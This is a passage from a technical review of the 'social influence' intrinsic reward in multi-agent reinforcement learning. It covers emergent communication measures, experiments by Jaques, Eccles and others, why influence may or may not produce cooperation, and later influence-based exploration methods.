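Within each game, the symbol determines the reply. If the sender uses both symbols equally often, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. But if a researcher pools the two games, each symbol precedes each action half the time, and the coordination score is zero. In Cleanup, the same message could lead one agent to go to the orchard and another to stay at the river, depending on where each one was.

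### Which of the original measures hold up

Speaker consistency is evidence only of signalling, not of whether any agent listened. In Jaques and colleagues' agents, moves and symbols share most of the network, the same design that caused the trouble in the matrix games. But the control agents share their layers too, so a by-product of this sharing does not easily explain why the influence agents scored higher. The influence reward probably did make the symbols more informative about the sender's actions. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey co-written by Angeliki Lazaridou, who also worked on the influence project, likewise lists speaker consistency as a measure of signalling and warns that signalling does not guarantee communication.

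As games A and B show, the control agents' low coordination score does not prove that they ignored each other. A high score would not prove that they listened either, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as sufficient evidence, because two agents in Cleanup can react to the same event. If one agent sends a particular symbol whenever apples appear, and another turns towards apples whenever it sees them, the symbol will predict the turn even if the second agent ignores all messages.

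Restricting the analysis to moments of high influence avoids much of this problem but makes the result partly circular. Influence is high when a symbol strongly shifts the listener's action probabilities, so symbols and actions should be related at those moments. The result still shows that, at least for the best pair of agents, the relationship was consistent enough to be detected when different situations were pooled. Small samples can also inflate the score. With nine symbols and nine actions, mutual information estimated from counts is about 0.03 nats too high with 1,000 steps, but about 0.3 nats too high with 100. Picking the best of the 20 possible pairings of sender and listener inflates the score further.

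The influence score is the most reliable measure of listening, because it comes from changing the message and holding everything else fixed. Lowe and colleagues developed a variant of it at about the same time and recommend it for this purpose. But the finding that influence exceeds its average on fewer than 10% of steps shows only how influence is distributed, not how large it is. Agents that were barely listening in the smallest matrix game produced a similar pattern, with influence within 2% of its minimum in 89% of rounds. The pattern in Cleanup could therefore come from selective listening or from very little listening. The average influence in nats, for both the influence agents and the controls, would help to distinguish the two. Even a high average would not show that the messages were useful, since the senders were trained to maximise influence.

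The correlation between being influenced and earning more could arise even if the messages did no good. Jaques and colleagues normalised the values within each group, so the correlation cannot arise merely because some settings produced groups with both more influence and higher rewards. But agents within a group also differ. An agent that has learned little may repeat the same action regardless of what it sees or hears, so it earns few apples and other agents cannot influence it. An agent in the orchard has more opportunities to eat than one at the river, and may also have more decisions that a message could change.

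Normalising within groups also means that the correlation can't show whether groups with more influence earned more in total. A listener that learns where the apples are may reach them before its neighbours do, without raising the group's total reward. The correlation is still consistent with useful messages, and it counts against the idea that senders mostly misled their listeners.

The better evidence for that is the influence agents' higher collective reward compared with controls that had the same channel. Researchers often infer listening from a gain in reward. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares agents with and without a channel, and finds no clear gain for agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (0.017 ± 0.022 in one task and −0.030 ± 0.155 in another). *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement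 Learning* (2026) measures listening by the reward gained from communication too. It also gives an example of an agent that cannot see its prey but turns towards it as soon as a teammate reports finding it.

Such gains can be misleading because a communication channel adds capacity to the network, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate. Jaques and colleagues' controls largely address this problem because they had the same extra capacity. However, the symbol and move outputs share layers, so training the symbols for influence could have improved features that the move output also uses. Some of the gain may therefore not have come from the messages.

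Lowe and colleagues generally advise intervening on the messages to see what changes. For Cleanup and Harvest, one could let trained groups play while replacing each symbol with one the same agent sent at another time. Blanking the channel would be a worse test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when those inputs carry no useful information. If the group collected fewer apples with the shuffled symbols, the timing and content of the messages must have mattered. The test would also capture effects that appear many steps later, which the influence reward and the coordination score miss because they measure only effects on the listener's next action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that measures over several steps could be more accurate, and that it is unclear how any of these measures relate to the true quality of communication.

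## Does rewarding a speaker for influence teach communication in other tasks?

The most direct test outside Cleanup and Harvest suggests that rewarding a speaker for influence doesn't teach communication. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) tested this reward in two fully cooperative tasks and found no benefit in either. Two other incentives, one for the speaker and one for the listener, worked well in the same tasks. Angeliki Lazaridou worked on both this paper and the original influence paper.

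### Two tasks in which messages help

In the first task, a speaker and a listener each see a picture of a handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum of the two digits. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Without help from the speaker, the listener can only guess the other digit, so it is right about one time in ten. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as successful if the average reward ended above 0.2.

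The second task, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps. Four tunnels lead down from a corridor at the top of the map, and a treasure lies at the bottom of one of them. The collector can enter the tunnels but sees only two cells in each direction. The finder walks along a separate corridor below the tunnels, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. Each agent sends one of five symbols per step. Both get a reward of 1 when the collector reaches the treasure, which then reappears in a random tunnel. A run counted as successful here if it scored above 13, the best final score in 50 runs without a message channel.

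The table shows the share of successful runs out of 50, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Added incentive | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (0–7%) | 28% (18–42%) |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% (0–7%) | No significant gain in reward |
| Listening incentive | 88% (76–94%) | 64% (50–76%) |
| Signalling incentive | 98% (90–100%) | 84% (71–92%) |
| Both listening and signalling | 100% (93–100%) | 94% (84–98%) |

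In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) repeated part of the Treasure Hunt experiment with 12 runs per method. Five runs succeeded without an incentive, all 12 with the signalling incentive, and all 12 with both. They quoted the earlier result for the influence reward instead of rerunning that method, so the negative finding still comes from a single group.

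### Influence without information

Eccles and colleagues argue that the influence reward would not help, because the most influential way of sending messages to a fixed listener does not depend on what the speaker sees.

Suppose a treasure lies to the left or the right, equally often, and only the speaker can see it. The listener goes left with probability 0.9 after symbol A and 0.4 after symbol B. If the speaker sends both symbols equally often, the listener's marginal probability of going left is 0.65. The influence rewards are then

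A: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.35) ≈ 0.168 nats

B: 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.65) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.35) ≈ 0.129 nats

Neither calculation uses the treasure's position. A speaker that sends A for left and B for right earns about 0.148 nats per message on average, and so does one that chooses symbols by coin toss. Yet the listener finds the treasure 75% of the time with the first speaker and 50% with the second. Because A earns slightly more than B, training would raise A's share of messages to about 53%, where both symbols earn 0.149 nats. This shift would be the same wherever the treasure was.

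The reward can even favour the coin-tosser over a perfectly reliable speaker. If the program weights the symbols by the speaker's own policy, the reliable speaker earns nothing, like the influencer that reliably signalled apples, while the coin-tosser still earns 0.148. The Treasure Hunt experiment probably avoided this problem because the listener calculated the influence, so the reward there was more likely neutral towards information than biased against it.

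*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case in which two agents take turns sending messages and waiting for a reply. If the replies are predictable, both agents can pick messages at random and earn the maximum reward for control over what happens next, without doing anything useful together.

Jaques and colleagues argued that a listener trained on the game's reward would learn to ignore useless messages. The coin-tosser's listener should learn this too, since A and B contain no information about the treasure. But when the listener stops responding, the speaker loses its influence reward without having learned what to send instead.

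### The starting problem

At the start of training, the speaker's symbols are close to random, so the listener gains little by responding to them. If it doesn't respond, the speaker's choice of symbol affects neither the game's reward nor the influence reward, so the speaker isn't rewarded for making its messages informative. In the digit-sum task, speakers with the influence reward appeared unable to gain any influence.

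Eccles and colleagues point out that accidentally sending slightly informative messages doesn't break this deadlock in tasks where the listener has a single best action without messages. Suppose the treasure is on the left 70% of the time, so a listener without messages should always go left. If the speaker sends the matching symbol 60% of the time, the treasure is still on the left 61% of the time when it sends B, the symbol for right. Going left remains the best reply to both symbols until the speaker is right more than 70% of the time, so the speaker gets no reward for improving up to that point. An entropy bonus on messages makes that point harder to reach by pushing the speaker back towards random symbols.

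The digit-sum task should be easier in this respect. All ten digits are about equally likely, so even a weak hint could improve the listener's guess. The researchers repeatedly calculated each agent's best response to its partner's current policy to check how much the agent could gain from the channel. Without an added incentive, the possible gains stayed low for both agents throughout training. A hint that helps only slightly may be too hard to learn from.

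The problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), robots evolved to find food, and a useful signal appeared in two of three runs. In the third, they solved the task without one. When the robots also had a compass pointing to the food, the signal disappeared. Communication therefore needs information that the receiver lacks, but having such information doesn't guarantee that communication will start. Three runs are too few to estimate how often it does.

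### Rewarding each agent for its own half

The two successful incentives avoid the deadlock because neither depends on the other agent having started to communicate.

The *signalling incentive* rewards the speaker for mutual information between its message m and x, everything it has seen and received so far:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where H is entropy. The first term is high if the speaker uses many symbols overall, and the second is low if its choice is predictable from what it has seen. In the treasure example, the coin-tosser scores 0 and the reliable speaker scores 0.69 nats, even if nobody is listening. The influence reward also encourages variety, but it does not encourage the speaker to tie its symbols to what it sees.

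Maximising this quantity directly worked poorly, so the researchers changed it. They still rewarded variety overall, but set a moderate target for H(m | x), typically half the maximum, instead of zero. This leaves some randomness in the speaker's choices while it learns.

The *listening incentive* rewards the listener for the distance

Σₐ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the listener takes action a, x′ is its history with the messages removed, and π̄ is an estimate of what it would do on average without them. The listener in the example scores |0.9 − 0.65| + |0.1 − 0.35| = 0.5 after A and the same after B. A listener that ignores messages scores 0.

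This is close to giving an influence reward to the listener instead of the speaker. Rewarding the listener works better because the listener can change its own responses, whereas a speaker cannot influence an agent that ignores it.

A responsive listener also gives the speaker a reason to be informative. When the treasure is on the left, the example listener finds it with probability 0.9 after A and 0.4 after B. When the treasure is on the right, the probabilities are 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. The speaker can therefore learn from the game's reward alone to send A for left and B for right, even if the listener's initial responses were arbitrary.

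The digit-sum results fit this account. With the listening incentive, the amount the speaker could gain from the channel rose before the amount the listener could gain did. With the signalling incentive, the listener's potential gain rose first.

The incentives also taught the collector to respond to messages in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues took the pair of agents with the median score among runs that used both incentives, and replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. The collector got close to the bottom of that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 with the original messages.

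However, that finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and its main symbol for "treasure here" was correct about 75% of the time. The collector had to search the other three tunnels by itself. The incentives help agents start using the channel, but most ways of satisfying them don't help with the task, so the agents still have to learn from the game's reward which messages are useful.

Rewarding a speaker for influence may not teach communication in harder tasks. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* tested both incentives in a game where two agents each see a photograph from one of ten categories and must name the category of the other agent's photograph. The agents earned an average reward of 0.142, close to what guessing would earn. In a second game, where two agents had to open doors in the right order, they earned 0.729 out of 1. Agents that learned to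 send messages from which they could reconstruct their own view did better, earning 0.348 in the first game and 0.984 in the second. That method ties messages to what the sender sees without rewarding any effect on the listener.

### When an influence term did help

A later experiment had more success rewarding a speaker for influence, but it combined the reward with other training. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to send messages to another agent navigating small grid worlds. The sender learned to predict what would happen next from its own message and the other agent's action, and to make consecutive messages predictable from one another.

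The sender was also rewarded for how much its message changed the listener's action probabilities, multiplied by a measure of usefulness. This measure combined how much the message raised the listener's estimate of its future reward with how much better than expected the listener's action turned out. If the result was negative, the sender got no reward for influence.

The researchers then fixed the sender's network and trained new listeners on tasks that the sender had not seen. When they removed the influence term from the sender's training, listeners needed almost twice as many steps to reach the same performance, and in two tasks their final performance was clearly worse. They ran 30 seeds per method, so this is fairly strong evidence that the term helped. It doesn't show that influence would have helped without the usefulness measure, because they removed the two together.

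The same experiment included listeners that received random messages. These messages had a very large measured influence throughout training, larger in several tasks than that of the trained sender's messages, but the listeners often failed the harder tasks. This seems to be evidence that listeners don't reliably learn to ignore useless messages, but Martinez and colleagues measured influence by comparing the listener's response to a message with its response to a blank one. A listener trained on random messages had no practice with blanks, so part of the measured influence may be an odd response to an unfamiliar input.

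Work with language models also suggests that listening is a good place to start. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that extra training in listening dramatically raised success in a game about finding an impostor, and that rewarding speakers for changing others' beliefs raised it further. Training the models to listen also improved what they said. But these models already shared a language, so they did not face the original starting problem.

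### Why might Cleanup and Harvest be different?

Rewarding influential messages helped in Cleanup and Harvest but not in the digit-sum task or Treasure Hunt. Nobody appears to have run an experiment to find out why, but the existing results make some explanations less likely.

The length of play is one of the weaker explanations for why the influence reward did not help in the digit-sum game. Jaques and colleagues warned that useful communication might depend on repeated interaction, and that game ends after a single message. But the reward also did not help in Treasure Hunt, where the same two agents exchange messages for 500 steps.

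The failure in Treasure Hunt may also be partly because the reward measures influence only one step ahead, while a message about a tunnel may matter many steps later. Eccles and colleagues found that a listening incentive based only on the latest message brought no improvement, but the version based on all earlier messages did. The one-step limit cannot explain the digit-sum result, where there is only one step, or the success in Cleanup and Harvest, where the reward had the same limit.

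The original games also had five agents instead of two. With four listeners, a speaker is more likely to get a response from at least one. Still, results in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* suggest that larger groups find it harder to start communicating. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) used a different training method with an optional listening incentive, which rewards a listener if its action probabilities change when one bit of a message changes. The table shows the average reward with and without this incentive. The first three tasks score agents by their distance from a target, so less negative is better, and the last has a maximum of 1.

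| Task | With listening incentive | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, one listener | −14.10 | −13.95 |
| One speaker, three listeners | −14.01 | −21.18 |
| Speaker and listener linked by a third agent | −23.94 | −33.74 |
| Six agents comparing numbers | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The incentive made no difference with one listener but helped a lot in the more complicated groups. Each figure averages only three runs, because Vanneste and colleagues ran five and dropped the best and the worst. They did not test the influence reward itself, so the number of agents could still affect it in other ways.

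Poor tuning is harder to rule out. For the digit-sum task, Eccles and colleagues tried influence weights from 0.01 to 10. At the highest weight, one nat of influence earned as much reward as ten correct answers, so the reward was not too small to matter. In Treasure Hunt they tried weights from 0.01 to 1, all well below the best weights for messages in Cleanup and Harvest. Their searches also did not include training messages on influence alone, which had worked best in Cleanup. But in Treasure Hunt they chose the smallest weight they had tried, which does not suggest that a larger one would have helped.

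Conflicting interests are a more promising explanation. In Cleanup and Harvest, the influence reward can offset a speaker's incentive to hide apples from its neighbours. A fully cooperative task has no such incentive, and the agents' main difficulty is getting communication started. This explanation is untested, because Eccles and colleagues studied only cooperative tasks and left mixed interests as an open question.

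It also leaves open how communication began in Cleanup and Harvest. The original agents' shared layers may have helped, since Lowe and colleagues found that such layers can make symbols informative by accident. The influence reward might then only have had to strengthen an existing signal. The digit-sum speaker makes no moves, so its symbols could not become informative in this way. Treasure Hunt's agents both move and send symbols, and 28% of their runs succeeded without any incentive, but the influence reward still brought no clear improvement. Shared layers may therefore help communication begin without being enough to make the influence reward useful. One could test this by giving the original agents a separate network for messages and retraining them in Cleanup.

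## Why would rewarding influence lead to cooperation?

The influence reward measures how much an agent changes another agent's behaviour, whether or not the other agent gains, so it doesn't directly reward cooperation. Researchers have suggested that it might still help by making coordination easier, spreading information or reducing the noise in learning. Any extra reward might have worked just as well. The evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations, and none of them guarantees cooperation.

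### Linking the agents' actions

Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence is arguably necessary for cooperation, giving the example of two agents that have to respond to each other to lift a box together. Since the influence reward is on average the mutual information between two agents' actions, it encourages agents to act in ways that others respond to, which could make coordination easier. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, started from a similar hypothesis. They added the mutual information between agents' actions to the training objective in one social dilemma and got more cooperation than without it.

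However, agents can also coordinate on a bad plan. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studied a game in which two agents each choose one of three targets to rescue and share a single reward. They earn 11 if both rescue target A, 7 if both rescue B and 5 if both rescue C, but lose 30 if one rescues A and the other B. Two methods that maximise mutual information were more likely to settle on the worse targets than a method that encouraged mutual information only in the more successful episodes. Neither of the two methods was the influence reward, but a short calculation shows that the influence reward has the same weakness.

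Suppose a follower always copies the leader's choice of target. If the leader always chooses A, the pair earns 11 each time, but the leader gets no influence reward because its choice never varies. If the leader chooses between A and B at random, the pair earns only 9 on average, but the leader gets an influence reward of 0.69 nats per choice. The influence reward therefore discourages the pair from settling on the best plan. Influence in this sense also isn't necessary for cooperation. An agent that cleaned the river on every step would help its group without earning any influence reward.

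### Revealing what others cannot see

An agent at the river in Cleanup cannot see the orchard, so it could benefit if another agent's actions showed whether apples had grown, as the influencer's movement code did. Seeing other agents' actions can't explain the whole gain, because control agents saw the same actions but earned less without an influence reward. The reward may also have made the actions more informative, although it didn't make messages more informative in either the digit-sum task or Treasure Hunt.

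Even accurate information doesn't always help a group. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), identical language-model agents played six games in which they could observe some of each other's past actions but couldn't send messages. In games where individual behaviour was broadly in line with the group's objective, letting agents observe more either raised the group's welfare or made no difference. In every game with free-riding or congestion, welfare was lower when agents could observe more.

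Agents in Cleanup can free-ride on others' cleaning. An agent may keep cleaning the river if it receives a signal that no apples have grown, but may leave if it learns that some have. Whether the group gains depends on how many others are still cleaning.

### Reducing the noise in learning

A3C adjusts each policy using a *policy gradient*, an estimate of which change to the policy would increase reward. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a sample of play. Other agents' choices add to the noise, since an agent may earn a high reward after a bad action because another agent did something useful.

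In the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues argue that influence reduces this variance by making agents' actions depend on each other. Suppose the influencee goes up with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.2 if it stays. If the influencer moves half the time, the variance in whether the influencee goes up is 0.248. Once we know what the influencer did, the variance averages 0.125. An influencer whose reward depends on whether the influencee goes up can therefore learn more from each of its own actions.

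However, maximising influence differs from minimising variance. An influencee that always went up would add no noise, but no agent would earn any influence reward from it. The reward also encourages influencers to vary their actions, which can make learning noisier for the other agents.

Jaques and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that variance grows with the number of agents. The example in that paper's appendix is more complicated. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 at random, and they earn a reward only if all choose 1. A single round then improves the policies with probability 0.5ᴺ, or about 3% for five agents. The agents learn nothing from the other rounds because they earn no reward.

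The variance of the gradient falls as agents are added, because most rounds give a gradient of zero. But the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average gradient divided by its standard deviation, worsens from 0.58 with two agents to 0.18 with five. If the other four agents copied the first, the first agent's ratio would rise to 1, even though the variance of its gradient would be about eight times as high. Linking the agents' actions would therefore make learning much easier in this game by raising the signal-to-noise ratio.

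Other work confirms that the noise can be a real problem. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analysed agents whose critic evaluates everyone's actions together. They proved that the additional variance is at most proportional to the number of other agents, and that it depends on the square of how much each agent's choices affect the expected reward. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses a simpler approximation:

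variance ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) · σ²(others' actions)

Other remedies are more direct than influence. Kuba and colleagues subtract a *baseline*, a reference value that reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. Lowe, Wu and colleagues give each agent's critic all the other agents' actions during training. In a cooperative communication task, agents with this critic reached their target in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for the same type of algorithm without it.

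If noise were the main obstacle in Cleanup and Harvest, such remedies should achieve much of the same gain. The closest test is the short one by Xiang and colleagues. MAPPO, whose critic sees the full state of the game, beat the influence reward in Cleanup but did worse in Harvest. MAPPO agents also share a policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. A better test would directly measure the gradients of influence agents and their controls.

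### Would any extra reward do?

Curious agents did about as well as agents rewarded for influence in Xiang and colleagues' version of Cleanup, so the benefit of rewarding influence may come from exploration. The original ablations cannot rule this out.

An extra reward could also help by distracting agents from the apples. In Harvest, an agent that spends time seeking influence eats more slowly, which leaves more apples to regrow. The group could then earn more without any agent learning to cooperate for the sake of later harvests.

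A bonus can raise the total this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as before, and a designer gives one player a bonus of 2 whenever it cooperates. That player now does best by always cooperating, while its partner still does best by defecting. Their combined payoff, not counting the bonus, rises from 2 to 4, but the partner is exploiting the player who cooperates. They would earn 6 if both cooperated.

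### A door that one agent can open or shut

Whatever the mechanism, the reward makes no distinction between helping and hindering. Suppose the influencer can open or shut a door. The influencee goes right with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. If both acts are equally common, the influencee's marginal probability of going right is 0.5. The influencer then earns

Open: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

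Shut: 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

The influence reward is the same whether there are apples or a trap behind the door, so any preference between the two acts has to come from the game's own reward.

We can work out how often the influencer would open the door if the influencee's responses stayed fixed. Let g be the number of apples the influencer gains by opening it instead of shutting it, β the weight of the influence reward, and m the influencee's marginal probability of going right. The two acts earn the same total reward when

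ln( m / (1 − m) ) = g / (0.8β)

and training should move the influencer towards that point. The table uses the best weights from the original MOA experiment, 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest.

| Effect of opening on the influencer's own reward | Opens the door (β = 0.62) | Opens the door (β = 2.52) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 apple | 2% of the time | 35% |
| Costs 0.1 apples | 44% | 48% |
| No effect | 50% | 50% |
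| Gains 1 apple | 98% | 65% |

If there are apples behind the door, a large influence weight makes the influencer help more often when helping lowers its own game reward. It also makes the influencer help less often when helping raises that reward, because the influencer gains influence by varying what it does. If there is a trap behind the door instead, the influencer does harm as often as it would have helped.

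Leaving the choice to the game's reward is a particular problem in a social dilemma, where that reward often favours the selfish act. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a game in which two agents collect coins. An agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. Taking the coin and leaving it can both affect where the other agent goes next, so both can earn influence reward, but only taking it earns a point from the game. Zhou and colleagues argue that KL divergence cannot capture how behaviour changes or select for changes that improve the other agent's reward, which limits its use as an incentive to cooperate.

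Game designers have even used a similar measure to make a character hostile. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger and colleagues designed an opponent to reduce the player's control over its own future. They also rewarded the opponent for being able to affect what the player perceives, so that it would stay close enough to interfere later.

### The trapped agent

Jaques and colleagues tested whether influence could motivate an agent to help when it had no selfish reason to. They trapped one agent in a box and gave another a special action that opened it. The apples outside the box never ran out. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Plain A3C agents never opened it once training had settled.

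In an example episode, the influencer's influence reward rose sharply when it opened the box on the second step. This is good evidence that the reward worked as intended. It is also evidence against a simple version of the exploration account, in which an extra reward helps agents discover what the game already rewards, because opening the box earned the influencer no apples. A curiosity reward might still have led it to open the box, since a freed agent is something new to observe, but Jaques and colleagues did not test this.

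The helpful act was also the influential one because of how they designed the game:

- The trapped agent could do little inside the box, so letting it out was the obvious way to change its behaviour.
- Freedom gave the trapped agent access to apples, and it didn't have to do anything it would rather have avoided.
- Opening the box cost the influencer very little, and the freed agent did not reduce its supply of apples.

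Suppose instead that the other agent started outside the box and the influencer could lock it in. Doing so would greatly change the other agent's behaviour, so the influence reward could encourage the influencer to do it. The original test offered no harmful way to gain influence, so it shows that the reward can motivate agents to help, but not that they would choose help over harm.

### Cleaning, sparing apples and fining

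Rewarding influence is less likely to lead to cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest. As Hughes and colleagues point out, selfish acts in both games bring immediate rewards, while their effects on the group develop over a longer time. The influence reward measures only an agent's effect on the other agents' current or next action, so it misses most of these slower effects.

Clearing a little waste, for example, raises the chance of regrowth only slightly, and only once the river is below the pollution threshold, so it is unlikely to change what a distant agent does next. In the MOA version, the cleaner also gets no influence reward for affecting agents it cannot see. It could still influence a neighbour at the river, such as by removing waste the neighbour was about to clean.

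When cleaning does change what others do, they may not respond by cooperating. Guo and colleagues suggest that some of their language-model agents began free-riding because they saw only their own rewards and may have overlooked how much the team's cleaning had contributed. An influence reward would count this shift the same as a shift towards cleaning.

In Harvest, suppose an agent can take the last apple in a patch while a neighbour is heading for it. The neighbour turns elsewhere if the agent takes the apple and keeps coming if the agent leaves it. Either choice can influence the neighbour, and the rarer one earns a larger influence reward. Greedy agents rarely spare apples, so the reward may encourage sparing them at first. But the incentive weakens as restraint becomes common, and sparing the apple doesn't help the orchard if the neighbour then eats it.

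Fining may also drive a greedy agent away from a depleted patch, which helps the group, but it may equally drive away an agent that was harvesting carefully. Jaques and colleagues accept that agents could have gained influence by threatening each other with the fining beam. They believe this did not happen because communicating information was the easiest and most effective way to gain influence.

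This explanation is convincing for the basic version in Cleanup. With the best settings there, even a shot that completely changed the behaviour of all four influencees would have earned at most about 0.4 in influence reward, while a hit reduced the influencer's reward by 1. The explanation is less convincing for the MOA version in Harvest, where the weight on influence was 2.52. An extra 0.4 nats of influence would have offset the penalty for a shot, and an act taken one time in ten can have up to 2.3 nats of influence on each influencee. Counts of fines would show whether agents shot others to gain influence reward.

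### When influence and cooperation should coincide

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another without helping it. They say that whether the reward produces cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the influence reward and the game's reward.

They reply that messages may avoid the problem, because a listener can ignore those that don't help it. As the communication experiments showed, this may discourage useless messages without teaching the speaker to send useful ones. The reply also doesn't extend to physical acts, because an agent can't walk through a shut door or eat an apple that is already gone.

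Taken together, these arguments and experiments suggest that rewarding influence is most likely to produce cooperation under the following conditions:

- The influencee already responds to some of the influencer's actions, so there is influence to build on.
- It can ignore actions that don't help it, and it learns to do so.
- Helping it changes its behaviour more than harming it would, or costs the influencer less.
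- Its response comes soon enough for the reward to measure.
- What helps the influencee also helps the group.
- The influence weight is large enough to overcome the temptation to be selfish, but not so large that agents give up good behaviour to make their actions more varied.

The trapped-agent game was built to meet nearly all of these conditions, but Cleanup meets them only in part. An agent at the river can learn to ignore a misleading signal about apples, but if a truthful signal leads it to leave the cleaning to others, the agent may benefit at the group's expense.

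## How have later methods changed what counts as influence?

The original influence reward counts any change in another agent's next action. Later methods instead count changes in where the other agent ends up, in the reward it can expect, or in what it believes. Most of their designers worried that an agent can have a large effect on another without benefiting either of them. They tested these methods mainly in games where the agents share one reward, and only some compared them with the original influence reward.

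### Changing where another agent ends up

In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) at Tsinghua University looked for a way to help agents find rewards that none can reach alone. In their task Pass, two agents start in one room of a maze and earn a reward of 1,000 only when both have reached the other room. Each room has a switch, and the door between them stays open only while an agent stands on one of the switches. One agent must therefore hold the door open while the other goes through, and the second must then hold it open from the far side so the first can follow.

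A curious agent has little reason to stand on a switch just when its partner reaches the door. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a curiosity reward and a second reward for affecting where its partner goes next. In their first method, *exploration via information-theoretic influence* (EITI), agent 1 earns

ln[ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

where s and a are the agents' current states and actions, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. The lower probability averages over everything agent 1 might have been doing. Suppose agent 2 walks into the door, and agent 1 stands on a switch on one such occasion in ten. Agent 1 then earns ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats for holding the door open and ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats for not doing so.

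This resembles the PMI version of the original reward, with a state in place of an action. But a₂ appears in both probabilities, so EITI holds agent 2's choice fixed and counts only changes in the outcome of that choice. The movement code in Cleanup would earn nothing directly, because the influencer's step to the right changed which actions other agents chose, not where those actions took them. Conversely, under the original reward, opening a door earns nothing unless agent 2 then chooses its actions differently.

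That may be why the original reward did badly in Pass. When Wang and colleagues tested it there with curiosity added, agents did not learn to solve the task within 9,000 training updates, but agents trained with EITI did.

### Counting influence only when it matters

EITI pays for opening a door even if there is nothing behind it. The second method, *exploration via decision-theoretic influence* (EDTI), also takes account of how much reward agent 2 can expect afterwards. Agent 1 earns

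u₂ + γ · [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] · V₂(s′)

Here u₂ is agent 2's curiosity reward at that step, γ is the discount on future rewards, and V₂(s′) is the total future reward, from both curiosity and the game, that agent 2 can expect from the new situation. The expression in brackets uses the same two probabilities as EITI. It never exceeds 1, and it never exceeds the EITI reward for the same event.

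In the door example, the bracket equals 0.9 when agent 1 holds the door. Agent 1 therefore gets about 90 from this term if agent 2 can expect 100 in the next room, and nothing if agent 2 can expect nothing there, however much the door changed agent 2's position. An unexplored room has some value at first because agent 2 is curious about it, but that curiosity fades with each visit. Eventually the term rewards agent 1 only for doors that lead to reward from the game.

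A second maze tested this with three doors, only one of which led to the rewarded room. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated all three doors alike, while EDTI singled out the useful one and earned more reward. EITI did better in tasks where every interaction between the agents was useful, because it did not have to wait for accurate value estimates.

Even when influence is weighted by value, the reward is still biased toward rare acts, as the original was. Suppose agent 1 now holds the door nine times in ten, and agent 2 can expect 100 inside and 20 outside. The bracketed term is 0.1 for holding the door and 0.9 for leaving it shut, so agent 1 earns about 10 for helping and 18 for not helping. In Pass, the shared reward of 1,000 still makes helping the better choice. An agent whose interests differed from its partner's would have no such shared reward to offset the bias.

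Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on harder tasks, with five seeds per method. In one, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same moment, repeatedly, to earn 1,000. All the earlier methods they ran, including the original influence reward, struggled to earn anything, while EITI and EDTI learned the task. In another, agents could collect nine treasures worth 10 each or work together to catch a beast worth 300. EITI and EDTI learned to catch the beast quickly.

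Two of the controls help show where the gain comes from. In one, each agent received a share of its partner's curiosity reward, with no measure of influence on where the partner went. These agents also solved Pass, though more slowly, so part of the benefit may come from sharing curiosity rewards. In the other, each agent received its partner's whole expected future reward, and the agents failed to solve Pass. Wang and colleagues explain that this expected reward also varies with the partner's own exploration, which makes it a noisy guide to what the first agent should do. EDTI filters out much of that noise by making a comparison with what would usually have happened.

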